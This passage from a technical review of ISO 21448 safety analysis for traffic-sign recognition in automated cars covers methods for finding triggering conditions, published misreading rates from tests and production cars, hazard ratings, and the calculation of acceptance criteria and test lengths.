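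The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. Experts drew the arrows, assuming that the system was more likely to miss a vehicle if something hid it, if part of it lay outside the field of view, or if there were reflections. They also assumed that reflections depended on light and road conditions, which depended on the weather. The researchers then filled in the probabilities by counting cases in 80% of their data. For example, the probability of missing a largely hidden vehicle is the fraction of such vehicles in the data that the system missed.

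They used the other 20% to look for surprises. For every vehicle in this test set, they looked up how probable the actual outcome was according to the network, and then calculated a p-value:

p = (training cases with an equally or less probable outcome) ÷ (all training cases)

Suppose the training data contain 8,000 signs in clear view, of which the system missed 80, and 2,000 partly covered signs, of which it missed 1,200. A miss in clear view has a probability of 1%, and only those 80 cases are as improbable, so p is 80 ÷ 10,000, or 0.8%. A miss of a covered sign has a probability of 60%. There are 2,080 cases with an equal or lower probability (the 80 clear misses, the 800 covered signs that the system read and the 1,200 covered misses), so p is 20.8%. The network already accounts for the misses of covered signs but not for those in clear view, so an expert's time is better spent on the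 misses in clear view.

The researchers judged whole scenes instead of single vehicles. They flagged a scene if more than 5% of its vehicles had p-values below 0.05, with a correction for ties. In a scene with fewer than 20 vehicles, one vehicle with a p-value clearly below 0.05 is enough. On average, this flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine by hand.

Four lidars on the roof of a car collected the data, mostly on European motorways. The paper gives the size of the dataset as about 20,000 instances in one place and about 200,500 data points in another. In the scenes flagged for missed vehicles, experts suggested a new condition in 33 cases and found none in 29. They most often suggested dense traffic and the vehicle's dimensions, with 20 mentions each. They also noticed cars loaded on a trailer and eight cases in which the reference labels were wrong.

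The last step is to add a suggested condition to the network and repeat the test. If the condition matters, the network should explain more of the data and flag fewer scenes.

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed vehicles | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects how much of a vehicle is hidden | −49.5% | Accepted |
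| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Motorway or urban road affects missed vehicles | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Whether a vehicle is parked, stopped or moving affects missed vehicles | +29.0% | Rejected |

The result for road type was inconclusive because only 863 data points came from urban roads. The result for traffic density is stronger, but it shows only a statistical link. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third factor, absent from the network, could explain it.

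The method could plausibly be applied to a sign function, since a network could link missed or misread signs to light, weather, occlusion and sign type. Labelling would take the most work. Someone has to record the correct meaning of every sign and, whenever an expert suggests a new condition, such as flickering lamps, go back and mark every sign where it occurs. The method also can't find a condition that is absent from the recordings, such as snow if the test cars never drove in it.

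Adee prefers Bayesian networks to two older techniques that the standard also mentions. A cause tree, which traces an event back to its root causes, treats those causes as independent and as either present or absent. But low light and rain often occur together, and light fades gradually. Failure mode and effects analysis examines one weakness at a time, so it would miss a misread sign that becomes dangerous only when the map is also wrong.

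### Comparing nominal and disturbed performance

A list of suspected conditions still needs testing. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), from the Graz research centre Virtual Vehicle and Graz University of Technology, propose measuring how a function performs in ideal conditions, then adding one potential triggering condition and measuring again. Their example is emergency braking on a test robot that has four lidars and does not read signs.

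In the ideal scenario, the robot drives towards a stationary object on a dry road in clear weather. At 50 km/h, with a response time of one second and braking at 5 m/s², the researchers' formula gives a minimum safe distance of about 40 metres. They then take conditions one at a time from a database that ranges from broad categories, such as weather, to precise ones, such as heavy snow. For each condition, they record on an analysis sheet how it affects sensing, data processing, decisions or braking, what harm might follow, and which countermeasure might help. Heavy fog, with visibility under 200 metres, may make the robot detect objects that aren't there and brake unnecessarily. Heavy rain, above 7.6 mm an hour, makes the road slippery, so 40 metres may no longer be enough.

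Their treatment of rain conflicts with Czarnecki and Kuwajima's scheme, in which a slippery road worsens the consequences of an error but cannot trigger one. Two teams analysing the same function could therefore list different conditions, depending on whose definition they used.

The group later built the idea into a commercial test program from the company AVL. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool*, Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023) translate each condition into numbers that a simulator can use. Heavy snow becomes a maximum visibility of 500 metres, a brightness between 1 and 2,000 lux and a reduction factor of 0.8 on road friction. For heavy snow at night, the program uses the stricter of the two brightness limits, which is less than 1 lux. By varying these values, engineers can find the threshold at which the function starts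 to perform worse and a potential condition becomes an actual one. Taking the stricter value is simple, but it can miss effects that only the combination produces, such as snowflakes reflecting the headlights into the camera.

Both papers describe a procedure and report no measurements. To apply it to signs, engineers could drive towards a clean 50 sign in daylight and note the distance at which the recogniser first outputs the correct limit. They would then repeat the approach in fog, at night or with a dirty windscreen, and check whether the car still had time to slow down.

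This would work for conditions that degrade the image. It would not reveal a sign type missing from the specification, because the system would also fail on that sign in ideal conditions, so the comparison would show no difference. The project behind the AVL work excluded insufficiencies of specification from its scope. A team using the method for signs would have to search for missing types separately.

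### Why no list can be shown to be complete

Each of these methods can add triggering conditions to a list, but none can show that the list is complete. One reason is the number of possible combinations. The twenty conditions in the table above form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even without separating light rain from heavy rain. Many combinations are harmless or impossible, but developers can't assume that a combination is safe just because each condition is safe on its own. For example, a system may be able to read a half-covered sign at noon but not at dusk.

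Adee counts such combinations as one of three sources of unknown scenarios. Another is a listed condition whose effect on the system is unknown, such as hail in a project that has never tested in hail. Testing can resolve these cases one by one. The third source is conditions that nobody has thought of. Roads also keep changing, as with the delivery robots that Adee describes gradually becoming part of traffic. For signs, the equivalent would be a new type of electronic display introduced after the car has gone on sale.

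A team might decide to stop when further analysis finds nothing new. Adee and colleagues consider a similar rule for their method, in which the experts are satisfied once few enough scenes are flagged. They conclude that the resulting model could still be wrong. Becker and colleagues say that their lists do not cover every possible condition, and Expósito Jiménez and colleagues call the number of triggering conditions in the real world infinite.

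Developers can come closest to a complete list when they cover the official rules. Countries publish the designs of their road signs, so a team can compare its list of sign types with the catalogue of every country in the ODD. This would catch many missing types, but not signs that a local authority or construction firm designed itself. No such catalogue exists for the ways signs fade, bend or get hidden by trees.

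The research literature gives little guidance on how much searching is enough. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, examined 51 papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found that researchers had paid too little attention to human factors and had no common criteria for evaluating SOTIF measures. The lack of common criteria makes it hard to compare the methods described here. Nobody has run STPA and the Bosch method on the same sign recogniser and counted what each one missed.

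The review also found that many methods depended on expert judgement or on data of limited coverage, and that several still needed validation on real roads. One accident database used in this research covers only Germany, which would be a serious limitation for a function that must recognise signs that vary by country. One of the reviewed studies, *Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF* (Hacker and Seewig, 2023), uses typical weaknesses of neural networks, such as limited robustness, to detect a sign recogniser's errors.

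The first list of conditions will be incomplete, so it matters what developers do with those they find later. Adee criticises the standard for lacking a loop that returns conditions found in testing to the original safety analysis. Suppose a test car misreads a speed limit on a new electronic sign. Engineers could add pictures of that sign to the training data and stop there. If they also went back to the analysis, they might find that the sign's lamps flicker at a rate the camera can't capture, and that the same problem affects other signs the car hasn't yet encountered.

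## How often signs are misread, and in which conditions

Published error rates for sign recognition range from under 2% to 95%, largely because researchers measure different things. An error can mean that the software assigns a cropped picture to the wrong sign type, that it misses a sign, or that the dashboard shows the wrong speed limit. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) explain that a test needs a criterion, a metric, a set of conditions and a reference for the right answer. They found no common method for testing perception on real roads.

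Few studies separate misread signs, unread signs and signs that the car read correctly but that did not apply to it.

### Cropped images

*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) combines existing datasets and images from the internet into a benchmark called TS-1M. TS-1M has about 1.27 million pictures of 454 types of sign, including copies altered with software, and 233,611 of the pictures are reserved for testing. The paper compares 19 models and counts an error whenever a model's first choice of sign type is wrong. The table gives the error rates of three of the models.

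| Model | All test pictures | Pictures under 30 × 30 pixels | Types with fewer than 40 test pictures | Regions or datasets left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, a standard image network | 7.4% | 12.3% | 16.2% | 11.0% |
| ConvNeXt, a more modern image network | 5.7% | 9.1% | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| CLIP, which matches images with text | 4.7% | 6.9% | 7.1% | 6.5% |

CLIP did best overall, but it is about 59 times the size of MobileNetV3, a network designed for devices with little computing power. MobileNetV3 misread 19.1% of the rare signs.

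All of these errors are misreadings, because the researchers cropped the pictures around the signs and the models never had to find a sign or decide whether it applied to the car. The Qualcomm detector described earlier found only 73% of signs on difficult sequences. Combined with a classifier as accurate as CLIP, it would find and correctly read only about 70% of the signs in a single image.

The overall error rate also barely reflects poor results on rare signs, because every picture counts equally. If only 20 of 10,000 test pictures show a certain warning sign, a model that misreads all 20 loses just 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues therefore also report an average that gives each type of sign the same weight. On this measure, ResNet50's accuracy is 86.3% rather than 92.6%, and CLIP's is 90.8% rather than 95.3%. Neither average covers signs missing from the developers'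 list, since every test picture belongs to a listed type.

### Simulated weather and dirt

Researchers can measure the effect of a single condition by adding it to existing footage. A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built two datasets for this purpose. *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) introduced the one for recognising signs, and the other, CURE-TSD, is for detecting them in video. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (Temel, Alshawi and AlRegib, 2019) tested several detection algorithms on CURE-TSD. Under severe conditions, the share of signs that the algorithms found fell by 28 percentage points on average, and the share of their detections that were correct fell by 17 points.

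*Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) breaks down the loss by condition, using a related dataset called CURE-TSD-Real.

| Simulated condition | Loss of detection performance |
|---|---|
| Shadow | About 16% |
| Darkening, noise or blur | 30% to 48% |
| Rain, snow or haze | At least 48% |
| Dirty lens | More than 50% |
| Loss of colour | About 63% |
| Wrong exposure or corrupted video | More than 80% |

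These losses are relative to performance without the disturbance. A 50% loss means that the detection score halved, not that the system missed half of the signs. Corrupted video is more likely to be a fault under ISO 26262 than a triggering condition.

The results depend heavily on how strong the researchers make each disturbance. *DFR-TSD* (2020) notes that the snow at level 5 of CURE-TSD removes almost all of a sign's shape and colour. A human driver might not be able to read such a sign either. The algorithms date from 2019 or earlier, and current ones may misread fewer signs.

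Tests on real roads confirm that darkness makes signs harder to read, at least for simple software. iMOVE Australia's *Road Infrastructure Readiness Study* (2020) used modified open-source programs to analyse camera images from 1,200 km of driving. The programs correctly detected and categorised about 40% of signs by day and 20% at night. False or wrongly categorised detections equalled 120% of the number of signs by day and 180% at night. These figures apply to the software used in the study, not to the systems in production cars.

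### Ten frames of one sign

A car photographs each sign many times, so errors in single frames might cancel out. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested this at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They took image sequences from a German dataset, each showing a sign as a car approaches it, and added up to nine disturbances: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. They used weather records and street locations to choose realistic combinations.

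The test set contained 392 approaches, each in 28 settings, with ten frames per approach. The recogniser assigned the wrong type in 7.89% of single frames. Choosing the most common reading across all ten frames, with the latest frame breaking ties, gave the wrong type for 3.69% of the sequences.

That is a useful improvement, but far smaller than independent errors would give. Suppose each frame has the same probability of error, *p* = 0.0789, and all wrong frames give the same wrong reading. The vote fails if at least six of the ten frames are wrong, or if exactly five are wrong and the last frame is one of them, which happens in half of such ties. For independent frames, the probability is:

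P(wrong vote) = ½ × C(10,5) × p⁵(1 − p)⁵ + Σ C(10,k) × pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 10

Here C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of ten. The result is about 0.0003.

| Relation between the ten frames | Wrong votes | Roughly one sign in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% | 3,400 |
| Measured by Groß and colleagues | 3.69% | 27 |
| Perfectly correlated (all right or all wrong) | 7.89% | 13 |

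The measured rate is about 125 times the rate calculated for independent frames. The sign appears larger as the car approaches, so later frames contain fewer errors. Accounting for this would lower the rate for independent frames and make the difference larger.

The remaining errors could come from problems that spoil every frame of an approach, such as dirt on the sign. If this happened in 3.7% of approaches, and each frame in the other approaches had an independent 4.4% chance of being wrong, the error rate for single frames would again be about 7.9%. Voting would remove nearly all the independent errors but none of the persistent ones, leaving about 3.7% of approaches misread.

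Most disturbances in the Fraunhofer test stayed the same throughout an approach, as they would on a real road. Only motion blur and artificial backlight could change from frame to frame. Ten photographs through the same dirty lens provide much less new information than ten through different lenses. The error rate was still falling at the tenth frame, so longer sequences might help, although part of the fall occurs because the sign looks larger as the vehicle approaches.

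### Estimating when a reading is doubtful

If software could identify unreliable readings, the car could rely on them less. Groß and colleagues use an "uncertainty wrapper", a separate program that treats the recogniser as a black box and estimates the probability that it is wrong.

The wrapper sorts images into groups by conditions such as rain or darkness, using a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions). The developers count the recogniser's errors in each group on a separate set of at least 200 images. They use this count to calculate an upper limit on the group's error rate, with 99.9% confidence. In use, the wrapper finds the group for the current image and reports that group's limit. The version for sequences also uses how many frames agree with the vote and how certain the earlier readings were.

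The sequence version could guarantee an error rate of at most 0.72% for 65.9% of cases. The single-frame version's lowest guaranteed limit was more than twice as high, and the share of cases it covered was just over half as large. The sequence version also had a better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. Its score was 0.036, compared with 0.066 for the single-frame version, and lower is better.

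Multiplying the uncertainties of successive frames did worse, with a score of 0.049. If each of ten frames has a 10% chance of being wrong, multiplication gives a combined chance of one in ten billion, which is valid only if the errors are independent. In the experiment, this method was overconfident at almost every level of certainty.

The researchers tested the wrapper only on data within the recogniser's intended scope, not on unknown types of sign. The calibration images came from only 392 original approaches, each repeated in many settings. If the calculation treats every image as an independent sample, the wrapper's guaranteed limit is too low.

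### Production cars in Britain

In 2026, the British vehicle-testing organisation Thatcham Research drove three production cars for just over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km) and checked the speed limits they displayed. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Thatcham counted an error if the car showed the wrong limit after a change or missed the change, but ignored delays of up to two seconds. Thatcham also calculated the share of the distance for which the display was wrong, the measure on which EU approval is based. The figures in the table come from Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

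| Car | Error rate by distance | Error rate at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 8.7% | 25.7% |
| Tesla Model Y | About 2% | 17.4% |
| BMW i5 | 1.6% | 9.7% |

EU approval requires a system to identify the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance on a test route of about 400 km. The MG would just meet this threshold even though it gets one in four limit changes wrong.

The two measures differ because many errors affect only short stretches of road. If errors begin only where the limit changes, the error rate by distance equals the error rate at changes times the ratio of the average error length to the average distance between changes. On that assumption, the ratio was about a third for the MG and a sixth for the BMW. Measuring by distance therefore gives little weight to short zones such as villages, where a wrong limit may be especially dangerous.

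Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph, while the BMW made the fewest errors but much larger ones. All three cars displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5, 15 and 100 mph. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports Thatcham's warning that such readings can cause harsh braking or acceleration if adaptive cruise control uses them.

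Thatcham's results cover the whole speed-limit function, including any map data it uses, so a wrong display may come from a misread sign, an unread sign or an outdated map. The published rates do not separate these causes. Al-Ani said that the Tesla struggled with LED signs and in the countryside, where its map data was weaker. According to Autocar, Thatcham considers the three systems representative of 10% of those in new cars.

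Earlier consumer tests had not made these weaknesses obvious. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, had called the speed assistance "adequate" in both the MG and the BMW 5 Series, whose rating also covered the i5. Euro NCAP's road test was about 60 miles long, but Autocar reports that the new version will cover around 1,200 miles in at least three European countries.

### Electronic signs in Australia

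Australian road authorities and motorway operators have tested individual types of sign in more detail. The best equipment had little trouble detecting printed speed signs. In a road survey summarised by iMOVE Australia, a product from the camera supplier Mobileye identified 99% of the speed signs that human surveyors had found, while a program that analysed recorded video identified only 49%. These figures measure how many signs the equipment found, not how many it misread.

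Electronic signs were much harder for cars to read. The motorway operator Transurban drove seven production cars over 5,500 km of motorway in Queensland, mostly in 2018. According to iMOVE Australia's summary, the cars misread or failed to read electronic speed signs 65% of the time on open roads and 95% of the time in tunnels. Newer cameras may do better.

*Partially automated driving trial*, Transurban's account of its trials, gives three examples of sign-reading errors. One car misread an electronic 80 sign as 30, and a sign on an overhead gantry went undetected. In a covered section of motorway, a car read 80 as the symbol for the end of a speed limit.

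*Guidance and Readability Criteria for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems Reading Electronic Signs* (2020), published by Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, identifies LED flicker as the likely cause of misread electronic signs. The LEDs switch on and off too quickly for people to notice, but a camera uses a short exposure to avoid blur, so it may photograph the sign while some of them are off. *Investigating variable speed limit signs readability*, an Austroads summary of the same project, calls this flicker the main obstacle to machine reading.

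A sign's position also affects how reliably cars read it. In Melbourne, Transurban recorded more than 6,500 observations from 12 cars, which rarely read signs on tunnel walls correctly. In Sydney, most of its ten test cars had difficulty with such signs. In both cities, the cars read flashing signs more reliably than constantly lit ones. The published findings for these two cities do not include an error rate.

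The error rate for a condition also has to be combined with how often that condition occurs. NTRO (2019), an Australian transport research organisation, describes an audit of more than 8,000 signs on 25,000 km of Australian and New Zealand roads, less than 2% of the network. iMOVE Australia reports that 7% of speed signs in Queensland were partly or wholly obscured and 6% were in poor condition. In most other parts of the region, less than 1% were in poor condition.

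### Signs that did not apply

Test drivers have often seen cars obey signs meant for other traffic. Transurban's cars generally read printed signs well, but sometimes picked up signs on ramps while driving on the main motorway. Arup, an engineering consultancy, reports that cars in the trials also treated speed signs on buses and parallel roads as motorway limits. Neither company gives a rate for these errors.

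The closest figure to a misreading rate is for speed limits that apply only at certain times. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes daily tests of a Tesla Model Y with the company's Full Self-Driving system in Queensland. The drivers had to intervene more than 90% of the time at time-restricted limits, such as those near schools. Once, the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, when it did not apply.

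Zheng does not give the number of school zones the car passed or separate unread signs from signs applied at the wrong time. The result still agrees with a 2023 report for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, *Fahrerassistenzsysteme für die Geschwindigkeitsreduzierung bei schlechten Bedingungen*, in which Pohle, Günther and colleagues found that current systems are reliable only for limits without conditions. Cameras have difficulty with extra plates such as "when wet" and with limits implied by a town sign.

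### Conditions with and without published rates

The table sorts the potential triggering conditions by the evidence in these studies.

| Evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Rates from production cars | Electronic displays, time-restricted limits |
| Rates from other software on real roads | Darkness |
| Rates from simulation or cropped images | Rain, haze, snow, wrong exposure, dirty lens, blur, small signs, signs from unfamiliar regions |
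| Examples without a rate | Exit lanes, parallel roads, signs on vehicles, overhead signs, implied limits |
| No separate rate | Dirty, faded or bent signs, non-standard designs, roadworks, snow lying on a sign, distorting windscreens, a heavily loaded car, limits that end without a sign |

Some of these matches are loose. Wrong exposure only approximates low sun, and a test with signs from an unfamiliar region does not show whether a car would interpret 60 as miles per hour there. Groß and colleagues included dirt on signs in their simulation but reported only a combined rate for all nine disturbances. The nearest equivalent for leaves is the partial-covering test in *Beyond Accuracy*.

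Manufacturers warn drivers about some conditions for which these studies give no misreading rate. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, for example, lists roadworks, newly built roads and heavy shaking of the vehicle.

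## Rating the harm and setting an acceptable rate

An error rate does not measure how much harm the errors could do, so under Clause 6 of ISO 21448 developers list the ways the car could behave dangerously, rate the resulting hazards, and set an acceptance criterion (the level of risk that counts as reasonable) for any hazards they cannot dismiss. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this analysis extends beyond the operational design domain (ODD).

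### Severity and controllability

The ratings come from ISO 26262, which has three scales.

| Class | Severity of the injuries | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | So unlikely that analysts ignore it | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
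| 3 | Life-threatening, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe estimating a collision's severity from how the vehicles hit each other and how abruptly their speed changes. Controllability covers everyone involved, so it also depends on whether the driver behind can brake in time.

ISO 26262 combines the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with stricter development requirements at each step. Combinations too low for an ASIL get the label QM (quality management), the lowest class.

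ISO 21448 has no such levels. According to Putze and colleagues, developers only decide whether severity and controllability are zero, and they leave exposure out. They can drop a hazardous behaviour if every hazard it causes is either harmless or controllable in general, provided they document the evidence. If any hazard is neither, they need an acceptance criterion.

### A hazard in a function rated QM

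A function can have a SOTIF hazard even though ISO 26262 gives it no integrity level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at Qualcomm, illustrates this with a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is outside the ODD, on a similar road beside a motorway, but its software mistakenly locates it on the motorway. The car offers the function, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

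The engineers rated this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which makes it QM under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, the S2 and C2 ratings meant they had to assess the residual risk. They assumed this risk would be too high, so they required the car to confirm its location with different kinds of sensors.

The stated reason for the QM rating is that the driver is responsible for using the function in the right place, but the rating also depends on how rare the situation is. With the same severity and controllability, medium exposure would give ASIL A and high exposure ASIL B. Since ISO 21448 leaves exposure out at this stage, developers cannot dismiss a hazard just because it is rare. Similarly, developers of a sign recogniser might rate its faults QM because the driver can correct the speed, and still need an acceptance criterion for its misreadings.

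The Qualcomm paper is inconsistent about the threshold. In some places it requires further assessment if severity *and* controllability are above zero, and in others if severity *or* controllability is. "And" is correct, because it matches the paper's own results table and the accounts of Clause 6 by Betschinske and colleagues and by Putze and colleagues. With "or", developers would need an acceptance criterion for a driverless car that drives at 45 in a 50 zone on an empty road, because nobody on board can correct its speed, even though the error hurts no one.

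Werling and colleagues show how ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can be applied together to a lane-keeping system. A driver cannot control a violent steering movement, so preventing one requires an ASIL D safety mechanism, which can be a simple limit on steering force. The driver can probably handle the gentler errors that remain. These are usually rated QM, and ISO 21448 covers them with an acceptable rate, such as one failure to keep the lane every 1,000 hours. A manufacturer could treat sign errors similarly by limiting how hard the car accelerates or brakes in response to a new speed limit.

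Putze and colleagues consider the yes-or-no ratings a step backwards from ISO 26262 and criticise ISO 21448 for not justifying the change. They also find the zero classes inconsistent. A hazard in the zero class for controllability is controllable "in general" but may still injure someone occasionally, while a severity of zero means no harm at all, which is impossible for a hazard by definition. The yes-or-no ratings are adequate for deciding which hazards need more work, but not for deciding which to tackle first.

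### Three sign errors, with and without a driver

The table gives illustrative ratings for three errors. A manufacturer would need crash data and tests with drivers to support its own.

| Error | Attentive driver | No driver |
|---|---|---|
| Limit too high: 30 read as 80 on a residential street | S3, C2: the driver feels the car speed up and brakes | S3, C3: a pedestrian has little chance to react |
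| Limit too low: 120 read as 60 on a motorway | S2, C1: the driver presses the accelerator | S2, C2: the driver behind has to brake or change lanes |
| Missed stop sign | S3, C2: the driver has to notice that the car is not slowing down | S3, C3: only crossing traffic can prevent a collision |

If a car reads a speed limit as higher than it is, a collision becomes more likely and more severe. Suppose a child steps into the road 15 metres ahead, and the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 30 km/h, it stops after about 13 metres. At 80 km/h, it travels 22 metres before it starts to brake, so it hits the child without having slowed down.

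When the car reads a speed limit as lower than it is, the danger depends on how the car slows down. ISO 21448 gives emergency braking without a reason as an example of a SOTIF hazard, because a rear-end collision is neither generally controllable nor harmless. A car that only stops accelerating gives the driver behind much more time to react. The standard permits acceptance criteria that compare unwanted behavior with a familiar disturbance, such as a steering movement with a gust of wind. Developers could similarly require the car to slow down no harder than when a driver lifts off the accelerator.

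If the car misses a stop sign, even an attentive driver has little time to brake, because the driver expects the car to do it. Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h and normally starts braking 40 metres before the line. If the driver needs one second to notice that it isn't braking and another to press the pedal, only 12 metres remain, and stopping in that distance requires near-emergency braking.

All six combinations have severity and controllability above zero, so each needs an acceptance criterion, even though the risks differ greatly.

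### Principles for an acceptable level of risk

ISO defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts" rather than a number, but the standard lists four principles from which engineers can derive one.

| Principle | Requirement | Applied to missed stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) | The new system is at least as good overall as existing ones | The new model misses no more signs than its predecessor |
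| ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) | Developers reduce the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth | The car also checks a map, unless the cost is out of proportion to the benefit |
| MEM (minimum endogenous mortality) | The system adds very little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group | Deaths caused by the car, including at stop signs, stay below a fixed rate per person per year |
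| Positive risk balance | The system causes fewer injuries and deaths than human drivers | The car causes fewer stop-sign collisions than people do |

GAMAB is of little use for a first driverless car, because any predecessor relied on a driver to catch its errors. ALARP does not set a fixed limit, so two companies can reach different answers from the same evidence. MEM does set one. Railway engineers usually start from a natural death rate of 2 in 10,000 a year and allow a technical system to add no more than 1 in 100,000. Engineers must then divide this allowance among all the system's hazards.

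Positive risk balance has attracted the most attention for automated driving. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) links it to the German Ethics Commission's 2017 recommendations. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver as the benchmark.

The acceptable rate also depends on which human driver the system is compared with. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers approval of Level 3 cars, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers Level 4 cars, both treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a competent and careful driver (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*). That is stricter than a comparison with ordinary accident statistics, which include drunk and distracted drivers. *Finding Critical Scenarios for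 Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that data from human driving may not reflect the situations automated vehicles get into.

An annex to ISO 21448 shows how to turn accident statistics into a criterion for unwanted emergency braking. Developers divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, which gives the average distance between collisions. The system may brake without a reason at most once, on average, over that distance. This is cautious, since most unwanted braking does not cause a collision. A safety factor can make the criterion stricter.

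Here is a similar calculation for stop signs, using invented numbers. Drivers in a country cover 300 billion km a year and cause 2,000 collisions by running stop signs, or one per 150 million km. At an average of 30 km/h, that is one every 5 million hours. With a safety factor of two, the acceptable rate is one missed stop sign in front of crossing traffic every 10 million hours.

Because this criterion is an average, a car might meet it while missing the same stop sign outside a school every day. According to Putze and colleagues, Clause 7 also requires that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. The manufacturer would have to fix the problem at the school even if the average was good.

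### How long a test has to be

A validation target is a test result developers use to argue that the car meets the acceptance criterion. One of ISO's examples is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

To work out the number of hours, suppose that dangerous events happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The Poisson distribution then gives the probability that a test of T hours includes none:

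P(no event) = e^(−λT)

If λ is the highest acceptable rate, this is also the probability that a car exactly at the limit passes by luck. A worse car is less likely to pass. Developers choose a confidence level C, such as 95%, and make the test long enough that a car at the limit passes with a probability of only 1 − C:

e^(−λT) = 1 − C

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

The table applies this to BMW's example of one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours. The last two columns give the probability that a car better than required passes the test.

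| Confidence | Test length | Passes if its failure rate is half the limit | Passes if its failure rate is a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1,109 hours | 57% | 90% |
| 95% | 2,996 hours | 22% | 74% |
| 99% | 4,605 hours | 10% | 63% |

A car must therefore be much better than the criterion requires to have a good chance of passing. ISO's example uses a confidence level of 67%, but the standard does not set a minimum. Raising the level from 67% to 99% makes the test about 4.2 times as long. Betschinske and colleagues give a factor of 4.6, which does not match the formula.

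A confidence of 95% means that a car at the limit would fail 19 out of 20 such tests, not that a car that has passed is 95% certain to be safe. If a dangerous event occurs, the car has failed, and the developers cannot keep driving until they have enough hours without another one, because that would give a car above the limit extra chances to pass. They can decide before the test to allow one event, but at 95% confidence the test then takes 4.74/λ hours instead of 3/λ.

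Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with an earlier estimate, do give the probability that the rate is acceptable. If the developers start by treating all rates as equally likely, they get the same test length as above. Another common starting assumption, Jeffreys' prior, gives low rates more weight, which reduces the test length to 1.92/λ hours. Betschinske and colleagues advise against shortening the test this way without evidence that low rates are more likely.

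### A worked example with stop signs

Take a driverless car that passes 10 stop signs an hour, with crossing traffic at 1 in 100 of them. The acceptable rate is one dangerous miss per 10 million hours, where a dangerous miss is one with crossing traffic. If *p* is the probability of missing a sign, then:

10 × p × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

p = 10⁻⁶

The car is allowed to miss one stop sign in a million. For comparison, in the Fraunhofer test, which used artificially disturbed images, the combined readings were wrong for 3.69% of signs.

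Testers can count either every missed sign or only those missed when there is crossing traffic. The table shows how much this choice matters at 95% confidence for a test fleet of 100 cars that each drive eight hours a day.

| Car | Misses that count | Stop signs without such a miss | Hours | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No driver | All | 3 million | 300,000 | About 1 year |
| No driver | Only with crossing traffic | 300 million | 30 million | About 103 years |
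| Driver who catches 9 misses in 10 | All | 300,000 | 30,000 | About 5 weeks |

Counting every miss makes the test 100 times shorter because the testers do not have to wait for crossing traffic. The driver in the last row makes each miss a tenth as dangerous, so the car may miss one sign in 100,000. This assumes that drivers catch nine misses in ten. If they catch only half, the limit is one sign in 500,000.

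The calculation follows a formula in Annex C.2 of the standard:

A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

A is the acceptable rate of harm and R is the permitted rate of hazardous behaviour. P(E) is the probability that the situation is dangerous when the behaviour occurs, P(C) the probability that nobody then controls it, and P(S) the probability that the result is severe enough to count. In the example, P(E) is 0.01, P(C) is 1 without a driver and 0.1 with one, and P(S) is 1. That gives R = 10⁻⁵ missed signs per hour for the driverless car, or 10⁻⁶ per sign.

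Putze and colleagues identify three weaknesses in the formula, all of which affect the stop-sign example.

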